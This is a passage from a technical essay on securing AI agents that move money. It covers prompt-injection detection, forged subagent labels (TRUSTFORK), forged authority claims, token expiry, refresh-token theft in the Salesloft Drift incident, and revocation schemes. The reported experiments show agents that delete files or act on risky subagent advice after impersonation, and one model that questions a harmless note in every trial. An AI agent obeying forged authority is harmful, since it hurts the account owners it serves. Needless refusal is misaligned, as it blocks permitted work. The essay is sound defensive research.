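Their proposed detector compares each passage's actual source, which the software running the model can always identify, with the sender the model attributes it to. A small classifier estimates that attribution from the model's internal activity. If the model is treating part of a tool's output as the user's words, the software raises an alarm. In the researchers' tests, this separated attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly. The detector requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model would depend on the provider to run it.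 It also can't detect hidden instructions that don't imitate another sender.

### Labels on other agents

In larger systems, a lead agent called an *orchestrator* divides the work among subagents. It often sees a label identifying the model that runs each subagent, and an attacker may be able to falsify that label. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, TRUSTFORK, to measure the effect. Each of its 1,890 tasks has four subagents, one with a risky goal, such as carrying out an attack or ignoring a danger. The researchers tested 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three agent frameworks, and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

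When the labels correctly showed which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the labels were reversed, it did so in 74.6%. The false labels may not explain the whole increase, because the set of models behind the subagents also changed in the examples Mao and colleagues describe.

Even when another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range from 48% to 100% across the 16 systems. In the main group of eight systems, no subagent contradicted the risky response in 73% of tasks when the orchestrator could decide how many subagents to consult. A language model scored all these runs, and its scores agreed fairly well with experts' labels on a sample of 96.

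Proving to the orchestrator that the labels are genuine raised the final harm score in all three frameworks, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1. Mao and colleagues, who tested defences only on Minimax-M3, attribute this to the orchestrator relying more on a label that has been verified. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, and they recommend it as the most consistent defence. But final harm rose slightly in two of the three frameworks, so the evidence for it is mixed.

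The payment service still has reason to verify identity, because it uses the result to look up what the caller may do. An orchestrator is wrong to treat a verified name as evidence of good advice, because the name only shows who sent the advice.

### Settling identity outside the model

Whatever these rates are, the best argument for leaving identity checks to ordinary code is that a model can't verify who sent a message from its text alone. If the purchasing agent receives the same message once from Alice and once from a thief, and the model sees only the text, its input is identical both times, so no amount of training could enable it to tell them apart. The surrounding software has access to information that would distinguish them, such as the account that sent the message or the key that signed it. In the experiments, models often misused such information even when they had it.

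The Claude results in Leong's sweep support the view that newer models are improving, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future training may defeat the attacks they tested. But a model that resists every known wording of a false claim of authority still can't verify a plausible new one.

Leong also tested the alternative of using a program outside the model to check authority, in 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program checked each memory record before the model could read it, and rejected all 750 that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. It also compared each attempted deletion with a token that the model never saw, and blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted directory. The trials tested whether the program worked as designed, and they don't show how it would fare against someone looking for bugs in it.

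The program did not stop every attack. In 42 trials, a correctly signed record contained an attacker's request to delete files inside the permitted directory. The agent deleted the files in 31 of those trials after every check had passed, as happens with any confused deputy.

Telling a model to look for forged claims of authority before acting can help. When Leong gave ten models this instruction, five of the eight that had been deleting files stopped completely. GPT-4.1-mini still deleted files in all 150 trials. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Leong reported that this model recognized the forgery and deleted the files anyway, but withdrew that claim in October because the scoring had searched for words such as "fabricated" and so had counted responses stating that nothing was fabricated. In a related test, only 25 of 509 deletions came with any stated doubt about the claim of authority.

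Suspicion also produces false alarms. Under a similar instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials. A sensible rule is to let the model pause a payment it doubts and send it to Alice, but never let it authorize a payment based on its own confidence. An unfounded doubt then takes a minute of her time, and an impostor who convinces the model gains no new authority.

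Agents can also warn each other about suspicious requests. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, and another complied. When the two discussed the researcher's requests, the first recognized a pattern in them and warned the second, which agreed to stop complying.

### What this means for Alice's company

The company's chat software should look up the sender's permanent account number for every message, in every channel, and compare it with a list that the agent can't edit. The display name is only there for people to read. If the number isn't Alice's, the agent can still read the message, but the software should not let the message change her instructions or her grant.

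An account number identifies an account, but the person giving the number may have stolen it. For an important change, such as a new payee, the company should ask Alice to confirm through a separate channel that the same thief would be unlikely to control. It also needs a way for her to regain control if she is locked out. The two agents that rejected the "real owner" also dismissed every other form of proof offered, so a genuine owner in that position would have stayed locked out.

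An agent's authority should be sent outside the prompt. The program that runs the purchasing agent can hold the delegation D-1 and the agent's private key, and attach D-1 to each request without showing either to the model. The spending limit then stays the same even if the model acts on a message that Alice has raised it, because the payment service reads the limit from D-1. To raise it, Alice has to sign in and change her grant.

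The same protection has to cover every source of text because, as Leong notes, signing memory records does not stop false instructions in a tool's output. A casual request was enough to prompt an action when nothing prohibited it, so the company should block consequential actions by default, permit them one by one, and enforce these limits in code.

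## Setting and checking time limits

The simplest limit to enforce in code is a time limit. Jones et al. (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define three time fields. If Alice works in London, they might look like this in D-1:

```
"iat": 1796374500    issued at 08:55
"nbf": 1796374800    not valid before 09:00
"exp": 1796403600    expires at 17:00
```

The numbers count seconds since the start of 1970 in Universal Time, which is also London time in December. The payment service accepts D-1 from 09:00 up to, but not including, 17:00. The issue time sets no limit by itself, but a service can use it to refuse tokens older than, say, an hour.

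The standard makes all three fields optional. Software that checks the expiry time only when there is one will accept a token without one indefinitely, so the payment service should reject any delegation that lacks an expiry time. Two Internet-Drafts for agents require expiry times. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) requires one in every delegation, along with an issue time and a unique identifier, and *A2A-Auth* (2026) requires one in agents' own credentials, which must also be short-lived.

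### A delegation that outlasts its parent

Attenuation applies to time as well as money. A delegation may not start before its parent or end after it:

$$\mathrm{nbf}_{\text{parent}}\le \mathrm{nbf}_{\text{child}},\qquad \mathrm{exp}_{\text{child}}\le \mathrm{exp}_{\text{parent}}$$

Suppose the purchasing agent makes a version of D-2 that runs to 18:00, and the payment agent presents it with D-1 at 10:00. Both signatures are valid and neither delegation has expired, but the payment service refuses because D-2 ends later than D-1, which ends at 17:00. The service could instead treat D-2 as ending at 17:00 and make the payment. Refusing is better because the purchasing agent either has a bug or has been compromised, and someone should find out which before the end of the day.

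A service that checked only D-2 would keep paying until 18:00. At 20 payments a minute, the extra hour allows 1,200 payments, worth up to $600,000 under the $500 limit.

This comparison uses two signed numbers and no clock, so it needs no tolerance. If the service let each delegation end a minute later than the one before it, a chain of ten could run nine minutes past Alice's end time.

The payment service can make the comparison only if it receives the parent token. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that an agent can narrow without contacting a server. A narrowed token cannot outlast its parent, and a verifier can check the whole chain. According to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), in many existing systems only the issuer's policy stops a later delegation from exceeding an earlier one. In those systems, the payment service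 has to trust the authorization server to set the right end time.

### Clock error

The payment service compares the expiry time with its own clock, which may be wrong. Jones et al. therefore permit some tolerance, "usually no more than a few minutes". Suppose the service allows one minute and its clock runs two minutes slow. It stops accepting D-1 when its clock shows 17:01, and by then the real time is 17:03:

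$$17{:}00+1\text{ min (tolerance)}+2\text{ min (slow clock)}=17{:}03$$

At 20 payments a minute, this lets through 60 late payments. If they all come from the payment agent, they could add up to $30,000.

The same slow clock also causes false rejections. At 09:00 it shows 08:58, so the service refuses genuine payments until 09:01. A token the server has just issued can even appear to have been issued in the future. *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, a query about the OpenID Connect specification, notes that the specification has no rule on whether to accept such a token.

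A clock that runs three minutes slow adds less than 1% to an eight-hour delegation, but it can make a very short one unusable. If a token is valid for sixty seconds from issue, the slow service would refuse it for the full minute and then accept it after it has expired. A company that uses such short lifetimes should synchronize its servers' clocks and raise an alarm when one drifts. Widening the tolerance would stop the false rejections but allow even more late payments.

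### Choosing a lifetime

A thief who copies a token at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average. That is four hours for D-1 and five minutes for a ten-minute token. A short lifetime also limits how long an agent can keep acting after Alice withdraws her grant.

Short-lived tokens need frequent renewal. If each token lasts ten minutes, the purchasing agent needs 48 in Alice's working day, and if the authorization server is down for fifteen minutes, every agent stops. Long tasks can also be interrupted partway through. An agent that takes three hours to process a month's invoices should renew each token shortly before it expires and record which invoices it has paid, so that it doesn't pay them again after a restart. Renewal must not extend Alice's grant, which ends at 17:00, so a token issued at 16:55 should expire after five minutes.

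Token lifetimes vary widely between products. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, sets access tokens to expire after 30 minutes by default and allows lifetimes from five minutes to 48 hours. For agents that move money, the low end of that range seems right, provided the authorization server is reliable.

### Refresh tokens and standing access

Alice would not want to approve 48 tokens a day. OAuth avoids this with a *refresh token*, a longer-lasting credential that the agent sends only to the authorization server to get a new access token. Zendesk's refresh tokens last thirty days by default. Anyone who steals a refresh token can keep obtaining access tokens, so the short lifetime of each access token no longer limits how long the thief has access.

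The IETF's security guidance for OAuth, from January 2025, calls refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent everything the client may do. Where a client can keep a secret, such as a password of its own, the server must check that the right client is using the refresh token. For other clients, the server must either tie the refresh token to a key or replace it at every use. Replacement works like this:

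1. At 11:00 a thief copies the purchasing agent's refresh token, R1.
2. At 11:05 the thief uses R1. The server issues a new access token and a new refresh token, R2, and marks R1 as used.
3. At 11:10 the purchasing agent, which knows nothing of this, also sends R1.
4. The server sees a used token. It can't tell whether the thief or the agent sent it, so it revokes R2, and the agent has to ask Alice for approval again.

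The thief can still use the last access token until it expires. The method also works only if the real agent comes back. If the agent has finished for the week, nobody sends R1 a second time, so the thief can keep renewing undisturbed.

Honest agents also sometimes send an old token, because a network failure kept them from receiving the new one. The shopping platform Shopify used to let an app retry its old refresh token for sixty minutes. Under a change described in Shopify's *More resilient refreshes for expiring offline access tokens*, the app can now retry until it starts using the replacement, for up to thirty days. This spares merchants from reconnecting their apps, but a thief with a copy of the old token could presumably use it during that time too.

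A limit on idle refresh tokens does not cap how long access can last. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required partners' apps to adopt single-use refresh tokens by 11 May 2026, along with a thirty-day limit on idle ones. Each use restarts the thirty days, so an app or a thief that renews at least once every thirty days can keep access indefinitely, but a legitimate job that runs once a quarter will fail every time. Nintex (2026), which makes workflow software, warned its customers in August that workflows might pause for this reason until someone reauthorized them.

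An idle limit therefore also needs a fixed end time. This is simple to set for Alice's agents, because no refresh token should work after 17:00. Some apps still hold tokens that never expire. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* exempts every app created before April 1, 2026.

### Ending authority by time, task or number of uses

Alice wants the agent to stop when the invoices are paid, and a time limit is only a rough substitute for that. In an example from Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, a task ends on day 10 and the employee behind it leaves on day 30, but the agent reads customer data on day 45 because its token is good for ninety days. Kolhe, who works for the login company Okta, wants systems to revoke the token as soon as the task is complete.

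| Authority ends | The verifier needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed time | A reasonably accurate clock | The agent keeps its authority if it finishes early and loses it if the work runs late |
| When the task is complete | A reliable report of completion | A compromised agent can simply never finish |
| After a number of uses | A count shared by every copy of the service | A lost reply leaves the agent unsure whether it has used its authority |

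Ending D-1 when the task is complete fits Alice's intention best, but completion is the hardest condition to establish. The report of completion should come from the accounting system, which tracks unpaid invoices, rather than from the agent. A fixed end time is still necessary as a backstop. If Alice has 35 invoices to pay, she could let D-1 end after 35 payments, when the accounting system reports none left, or at 17:00, whichever comes first.

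The Authority Protocol from Blackburn and colleagues avoids much of the conflict between long tasks and short credential lifetimes by adding a session credential to its single-use payment credentials. The session credential lets the agent gather evidence and propose payments, but payment systems must refuse it as authority to pay, so the agent could work for hours without holding payment authority the whole time.

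### Replay within the valid period

At 10:00 the payment agent sends a valid request to pay a $480 invoice. An attacker who has recorded the request sends it again at 10:01, which is called a *replay*. The signature still matches and the time is still within the limits, so a service that checked nothing else would pay twice.

A single-use identifier, like the one in each DPoP proof, makes the repeat detectable. The identifier has to belong to the request or to a token for that one payment. D-1's own identifier doesn't work for this because the agent legitimately presents D-1 hundreds of times.

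The service can eventually delete the identifiers it uses to detect replay. *JWT compares client time with server time*, a message on the IETF's OAuth list, explains that rejecting tokens with an old issue time limits how long a service has to store these values. If each request is valid for two minutes and the service allows one more for clock error, it has to store identifiers for three minutes. At 20 payments a minute, that is 60 identifiers. If the service deleted them after two minutes, an attacker could replay requests during the third.

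If the payment service runs as several copies, they must share one list and check and update it in a single step, as with a spending total. When the agent repeats a request because it never got a reply, the service should return the original result without paying again.

Even with these measures, a compromised agent can still sign a second request, with a new identifier, for the same invoice. To catch the duplicate, the service has to compare invoice numbers.

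### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites. Drift held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts and other services because the customers had authorized it to connect to them.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took customers' OAuth tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that these included refresh tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the Amazon environment or why the company stored the tokens there.

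Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the attacker used the stolen tokens on Salesforce accounts from at least 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use. The attacker also used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens later, after confirming the theft on 28 August. The companies have not published the tokens' lifetimes or the date of the theft, so the attacker may have had working tokens for much longer.

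Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Fewer may have lost data, since the attacker failed at some of them.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet-infrastructure company, published the most detailed account by a victim. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the breach on 23 August. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for credentials customers had pasted into support requests, and found and replaced 104 of its own API tokens.

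Checking signatures and expiry times could not have raised an alarm, because the tokens were genuine and still valid. Salesloft told its partners to treat any *successful* login with a Drift token as suspect if it came from an internet address that Drift didn't use.

Kolhe blames the tokens' long life. Shorter access tokens would have made the attacker's five days in Cloudflare's account harder, but a ten-minute token is enough for a three-minute export. The attacker could also have used a working refresh token to get new access tokens as needed. The incident is a stronger argument for restricting where a token works. The attacker also tried a Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that few companies do this because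 someone has to set up the addresses by hand with every supplier.

Okta also recommends DPoP, which it sells support for. DPoP would have made the tokens useless without their private keys, but an attacker inside Drift's systems might have taken those too if Drift had stored them next to the tokens.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes a similar theft soon afterwards. From late October, attackers took valid tokens from Gainsight, another supplier with access to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce now requires partners' apps to renew tokens only from a list of approved addresses. This prevents a thief elsewhere from renewing a stolen refresh token, but doesn't by itself prevent the thief from using a stolen access token until it expires.

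## Finding out whether a grant has been revoked

Suppose Alice revokes her grant at 11:00, although D-1 does not expire until 17:00. The revocation changes neither D-1 nor the issuer's public key, so the signature still passes verification. The payment service can detect the revocation only from a statement made after 11:00.

The *revocation delay* is the time between the revocation and the moment the last verifier stops accepting the authority. If the agents make 20 payments a minute,

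$$\text{late payments}\le 20\times\text{revocation delay in minutes}$$

A service that checks only signatures and expiry times would accept up to 1,200 more payments from a token with an hour left. D-1 itself has six hours left, which would allow up to 7,200 payments.

Alice changing her mind is one reason to revoke a grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists others: a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory, a leaked credential and unusual calls. In the paper's scheme, a credential can be registered, active, suspended or retired, so an administrator can stop an agent without deleting the records an investigator will need.

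### Asking the issuer

The most direct method is to ask the issuer about each token, which is called *introspection*. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, gives the standard procedure:

1. The purchasing agent sends the payment service an invoice with D-1.
2. The service sends D-1 to the authorization server over an encrypted connection and proves its own identity. Without this proof, an attacker could submit guessed tokens until one turned out to be valid.
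3. The server checks the signature, the times, the intended recipient and whether anyone has revoked the token.
4. It replies that the token is active or inactive. If the token is active, the reply can include details such as its scope and expiry time. If not, the server should give no reason.

What counts as active depends on the server. If it doesn't link Alice's grant to the tokens it issued under it, it will still report D-1 as active after the grant is revoked. The company can test for this by revoking a grant and then checking whether the server still reports its tokens as active.

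Introspection adds a call to every request and reveals to the authorization server when and where agents use their tokens. Alice's company would make only one call every three seconds, which is a trivial load. A busier service may store each answer for a while to reduce the load. If the payment service checked D-1 just before 11:00 and keeps answers for five minutes, it will accept up to 100 more payments, totaling $500,000 at $5,000 each. The average would be about 50 payments, because the stored answer would typically be halfway to expiring when Alice revokes.

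Richer forbids storing an answer about a token past the token's expiry time and notes that highly sensitive services can store no answers. A payment service should store none and check the token immediately before moving the money.

### Downloading a list

The issuer can instead publish a signed list of revoked identifiers. The payment service downloads the list every few minutes and rejects D-1 if its identifier is on it. One download covers every token, and the issuer doesn't learn which tokens the service is checking. But the list grows with each revocation, and each identifier has to stay on it until that token expires.

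Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, make the list smaller by using as little as one bit for each token:

1. The authorization server gives D-1 a position in a long row of bits, and writes that position and the list's web address into the token.
2. Each bit starts at 0, which means valid. At 11:00 the server changes D-1's bit to 1. It then compresses, signs and publishes the list.
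3. The payment service checks D-1's own signature and times. If these fail, it normally doesn't need the list.
4. It downloads the list and checks the list's signature, address and expiry time.
5. It reads the bit at D-1's position. If the position is past the end of the list, it rejects D-1.

For a million tokens with 1% revoked, the compressed bits take 13.7 kilobytes and a compressed list of identifiers takes 157.7 kilobytes, not counting the signature. The saving matters to an issuer with many millions of tokens but makes little difference to a company with a few agents. The IETF has approved the specification, and its editors were preparing it for publication in November 2026.

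The revocation delay can be almost twice the interval between lists. Suppose the server publishes a list just before 11:00 and the next one five minutes later. If the payment service downloads the first list at 11:04 and keeps it for five minutes, the revocation won't take effect there until 11:09. In the worst case, the delay approaches ten minutes, or 200 payments. The service can roughly halve this by counting the five minutes from when the server issued the list. Looker and colleagues recommend this for critical cases. For ordinary use, they recommend counting from the download, because it spreads out the requests.

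The list hides which token a service is checking, but anyone who can download it can estimate how many tokens the issuer has revoked. A service that remembers D-1's position in the list can also keep checking D-1's status long after the last payment. The issuer can obscure the number of revoked tokens by adding decoy entries, and can limit this tracking by regularly replacing tokens and giving each new one a new position.

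### Sending notices

With pushed notices, the service doesn't have to ask. The Shared Signals Framework, from the OpenID Foundation, defines how one system sends signed security events to another. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines specific events, such as the revocation of a login session. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the progress of a revocation into six stages:

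1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender puts a signed notice in its queue.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway that might accept the delegation starts refusing it.
6. No further action under the delegation takes effect.

A company that reports success at stage 3 or 4 may do so too early. Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways in front of file and database services. Two receivers each passed revocation notices to four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored each notice, but of the 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 still took effect. That is the number of calls assigned to the four isolated gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults occur. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and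 in 30 more on a second set of machines.

Another test used an agent that chose its own next step after each reply. When the revocation notice reached the gateways, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it reached only the receiver, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes. The company therefore needs confirmation from every gateway to know that a revocation has worked, and it should also check the payment records for anything that got through. These checks still miss a gateway that nobody registered.

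Ganesan would also send the revocation notice to the agent's side. The program that holds the agent's keys subscribes to Shared Signals and destroys the keys when the identity provider revokes access. A payment service that requires proof of possession would then refuse the agent even if the service never received its own notice. This works only if the notice reaches the program holding the keys and nobody has copied them.

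### Comparing the methods

Short-lived tokens can work without a separate status check. If a grant is revoked at 11:00 and each token lasts ten minutes, the authorization server refuses to renew the token after 11:00, and the last one expires by 11:10. The table compares this with the other methods, assuming that answers are stored for five minutes and lists are issued five minutes apart.

| Method | Longest delay and late payments | Load | What the issuer learns | If the connection fails |
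|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection for every payment | Almost none | One call for each payment | Every use of a token | The service has no status to rely on |
| Introspection with stored answers | 5 minutes, 100 payments | At most one call per token every 5 minutes | Roughly when each agent is active | The service can continue for up to 5 minutes |
| Downloaded list of either kind | 10 minutes, 200 payments | One download every 5 minutes for all tokens | That the service is running | The service can continue until its copy is too old |
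| Pushed notice | Usually seconds, but until the token expires if the notice is lost | One message for each revocation and recipient | Nothing about use | The service may not notice that anything is wrong |
| Ten-minute tokens | 10 minutes, 200 payments | One renewal per agent every 10 minutes | When each agent is working | Agents stop within 10 minutes |

Alice's company should probably use introspection for every payment, because it has the shortest delay and the company can easily handle the load. Ten-minute tokens are a useful backup in case a service skips the check. A much busier service could store answers for five minutes and delete them as soon as a notice arrives. The delay would then usually be seconds, or at most five minutes if a notice is lost.

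### Heartbeat-bound credentials

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a method for when the payment service can't reach the issuer. An agent has to include recent evidence that the agent above it is still running. If the purchasing agent is the parent and the payment agent is the child, it works like this:

1. Every ten seconds the purchasing agent signs a *heartbeat*, a short message that contains the number of the current ten-second period. It sends this to the payment agent.
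2. When the payment agent makes a request, the payment service sends it a random challenge. The payment agent signs the challenge together with its latest heartbeat.
3. The service compares the heartbeat with its own clock and rejects it if it is more than three periods old.
4. It checks the purchasing agent's signature on the heartbeat with a public key that it stored earlier. It also checks that the payment agent's credential names that key.
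5. It checks the payment agent's own signature.

If the company shuts down the purchasing agent, the heartbeats stop and the payment agent's last one soon becomes too old. Nobody has to tell the payment service. Deochake proves that

$$W_z\le W_{\max}+\Delta_h+\epsilon$$

- $W_z$ is the "zombie window", the longest time for which a child can still authenticate after its parent's revocation.
- $W_{\max}$ is the greatest permitted age of a heartbeat, here 30 seconds.
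- $\Delta_h$ is the time between heartbeats, here 10 seconds.
- $\epsilon$ is the greatest difference between the parent's clock and the verifier's.

The term $\Delta_h$ appears because a heartbeat contains only the number of its period. When the purchasing agent stops, its last heartbeat remains acceptable for the rest of that period and three more. That is 40 seconds if the agent stops at the start of a period, and about 30 seconds if it stops at the end. A clock difference of one second raises the limit to 41 seconds, or about 14 payments.

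The limit counts from when the heartbeats stop, which may be later than when Alice revokes the grant. An attacker who controls the purchasing agent could keep it running and sending heartbeats. The company would therefore need a separate way to shut the agent down, or it could have the authorization server sign the heartbeats. As Deochake acknowledges, the 41 seconds also does not include the time it takes someone to notice a problem.

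With the settings above, Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds against a limit of 40 seconds. With heartbeats every two seconds, the window was 7.8 seconds against a limit of 8 seconds. One test with three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds, which exceeds the 8-second limit. Deochake counts it as a pass without explaining the excess, which might come from clock error or from the time between test requests.

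Deochake also ran agents on GPT-4o-mini. After the lead agent stopped, five workers made 48 more tool calls over 11.9 seconds and then no more, which was within the limit of 20 seconds. Workers with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test and could have continued for almost an hour. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, stopping the top one shut out the other 48 within 16 seconds. The cryptography took 0.26 milliseconds per request in the faster implementation, and the whole scheme added 0.71% to the time for a set of typical tasks.

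Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth. This figure is 3,600 seconds divided by 40 seconds, so it assumes that OAuth tokens last an hour and that services accept them until they expire. If the tokens lasted five minutes, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. A connected service that uses introspection on every request would stop accepting a revoked grant sooner than one that relies on heartbeats. Deochake also states that introspection allows requests when the server is unreachable, but Richer's specification doesn't require this, and a service can refuse those requests.

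Services that often lose their connection therefore benefit most. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) also accepts the limit as established under Deochake's assumptions about clocks and keys. If a payment service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, its window grows to 70 seconds. A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats until every verifier has a replacement key, so Deochake keeps the key in secure hardware.

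The design has a weakness when a parent wants to stop only one child. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child, but the published procedure gives every child of a parent the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could use a sibling's copy.

Lost heartbeats can also stop legitimate agents. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending three heartbeats in advance lowered this to 0.01%. However, an agent with 30 seconds of future heartbeats can keep working 30 seconds longer after its parent stops, unless verifiers learn of a new key, though Deochake says that sending heartbeats in advance does not reduce safety.

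### Limiting actions instead of time

A faster agent can do more damage during any of the delays described so far. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares the problem to one in computer processors. Each processor keeps its own copy of some data from shared memory, and the copy goes out of date when another processor changes the original. A token is likewise a copy of a permission. Some graphics processors update their copies at set points in the work instead of at set times, and Parakhin proposes the same for tokens.

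A token would permit *n* actions, after which the agent has to get a new one. If the agent has used *k* of them when Alice revokes her grant, it can take at most *n* − *k* more before it has to ask for a new token, which the server will refuse. A faster agent reaches that limit sooner but can't take more actions.

Parakhin simulated this method and three others. Time passes in abstract steps called ticks, and each result is the average of ten runs. The three scenarios used these settings:

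| Scenario | Agents and their speed | Network delay | Token lifetime | Time between status checks | Action limit *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's payment agent is compromised | 10 agents in a three-level chain, each with a 50% chance of acting per tick | 10 ticks | 120 ticks | 40 ticks | 60 |
| An agent updates customer records | 1 agent, 100 actions per tick | 5 ticks | 60 ticks | 23 ticks | 50 |
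| A monitor detects unusual activity | 5 agents, each with a 70% chance of acting per tick, then a burst of 12 actions per tick | 10 ticks | 3,000 ticks | 10 ticks | 100 |

The agents took this many actions after the revocation:

| Scenario | Pushed notice | Fixed lifetime | Periodic status check | Action limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 14.9 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 32.3 |
| Customer records | 500 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 50 |
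| Unusual activity | 108.0 | 2,950.8 | 10.8 | 16.0 |

The action limit performed best only in the customer-records scenario, where the agent was very fast. In the bank scenario, it performed slightly worse than a fixed lifetime and much worse than a pushed notice, because slow agents take a long time to use up 60 actions. Periodic checks performed best in the third scenario.

Parakhin's headline figures are a 120-fold improvement over fixed lifetimes in the second scenario and a 184-fold improvement in the third, but both depend mostly on the chosen settings. The 120-fold figure is 100 actions × 60 ticks, divided by a limit of 50, so a limit of 500 would have reduced it to 12-fold. In the third scenario, the token lifetime was ten times as long as the simulation, so no token could expire.

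The simulation is most useful for checking that the program follows the formulas, though one result is doubtful even as a check of that. Parakhin reports an exact match for periodic checks in the second scenario, where the formula multiplies the agent's speed by the sum of the network delay and the time between checks. The match relies on a network delay of one tick, which gives 2,400. The scenario's actual delay is five ticks, for which the formula gives 2,800.

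This kind of simulation can't show how long notices take on a real network, how often they get lost, or what happens when the authorization server fails. It also counts every action equally. Parakhin points out that an attacker could choose the most harmful *n* actions, and that revocation doesn't remove data the agent has already read.

The idea is still useful for payments. If each token allowed ten payments and Alice revoked the grant at 11:00, the agent could make at most ten more per token, however fast it worked. An agent making 20 payments a minute would renew its token every 30 seconds. The payment service has to count the payments, and the token still needs an end time, because otherwise an agent with seven payments left at 11:00 could save them until the evening.

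### Replayed status answers

A signed answer that D-1 is "not revoked" can go out of date, just as D-1 can. Suppose an attacker who controls the machine hosting the status list saves the 10:55 list and sends it to the payment service at 11:30. The signature is genuine, and D-1's bit in that list is still 0.

A *freshness limit* stops this. The payment service could refuse any list that the server issued more than ten minutes ago, so the 10:55 list would be useless after 11:05. Looker and colleagues require the service to enforce the list's expiry time, if the list has one, but let the service decide whether to set a stricter limit. The list can also state how long to wait before looking for a new version. This field gives no protection if the service starts counting when it downloads the list, because an attacker could send the same old list every five minutes and each copy would seem new.

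*Sequence numbers* help a service avoid replacing a newer list with an older one. If the issuer numbers its lists and the service records the highest number it has accepted, the service can reject list 41 after accepting list 42. The gateways in the experiment by Liu and colleagues likewise reject any status with a lower number than the one they have. This also helps when notices arrive out of order, such as when a delayed notice restoring D-1 arrives after the one revoking it. However, a service that never received list 42 can't detect that the list is missing, and a newly started copy of the service has no earlier number to compare. Services therefore need a freshness limit as well as sequence numbers.

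Deochake proposes numbered heartbeats for places where clocks are unreliable. The service accepts a heartbeat only if its number is one to three higher than the last one's. Deochake gives a limit of 30 seconds for this version, but the rule as described doesn't guarantee it. An agent could save an unused heartbeat and present it hours later if the service has seen nothing newer. Each heartbeat would also work only once at a given service, so an agent that receives one every ten seconds couldn't make 20 payments a minute there.

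Introspection is less exposed because the payment service contacts the authorization server over an encrypted connection and checks the server's certificate. Stale answers then come mainly from the service's own storage. When a signed answer must pass through other machines, the service can send a random number with its question and require the same number in the answer. Saavedra Martinez makes timestamped status information an input to every verification, so a program can't complete the check without it.

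### When the status is unavailable

Suppose the authorization server goes down at 11:00 for twenty minutes, and the payment service has no recent status for D-1. If the service refuses requests, up to 400 legitimate payments have to wait, but if it allows them, a revoked agent can keep paying. If the service allows requests during outages, an attacker could also cut the connection to stop any revocation from taking effect until the connection is restored.

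As Liu and colleagues note, no protocol can notify a gateway of a change while the gateway is unreachable. The gateway can only stop after a set time or continue with information that may be out of date.

Looker and colleagues advise rejecting a token when any step of the status check fails, and Deochake also refuses by default. Refusing is right for payments, because most invoices can wait twenty minutes and a payment to a thief is hard to recover. It may be wrong for an agent that looks up a patient's allergies in an emergency, where a delay could do more harm than an unauthorized look at the record.

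A company can also allow a limited amount of work during an outage. For example, the payment service could keep paying known suppliers for ten minutes after its last successful check, up to $2,000 a day. The daily cap limits the loss even if an attacker causes several outages, provided that all the agents share a single cap.

Outages matter less if the service has another source of status. A signed status list can come from any host, so the company can keep copies with two providers, but introspection needs a second working server. The company should also test what the payment service does when the status server is disconnected, because a bug in the code that handles failed calls could let through payments that the company meant to refuse.

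## When a principal is revoked: sub-agents and unfinished work

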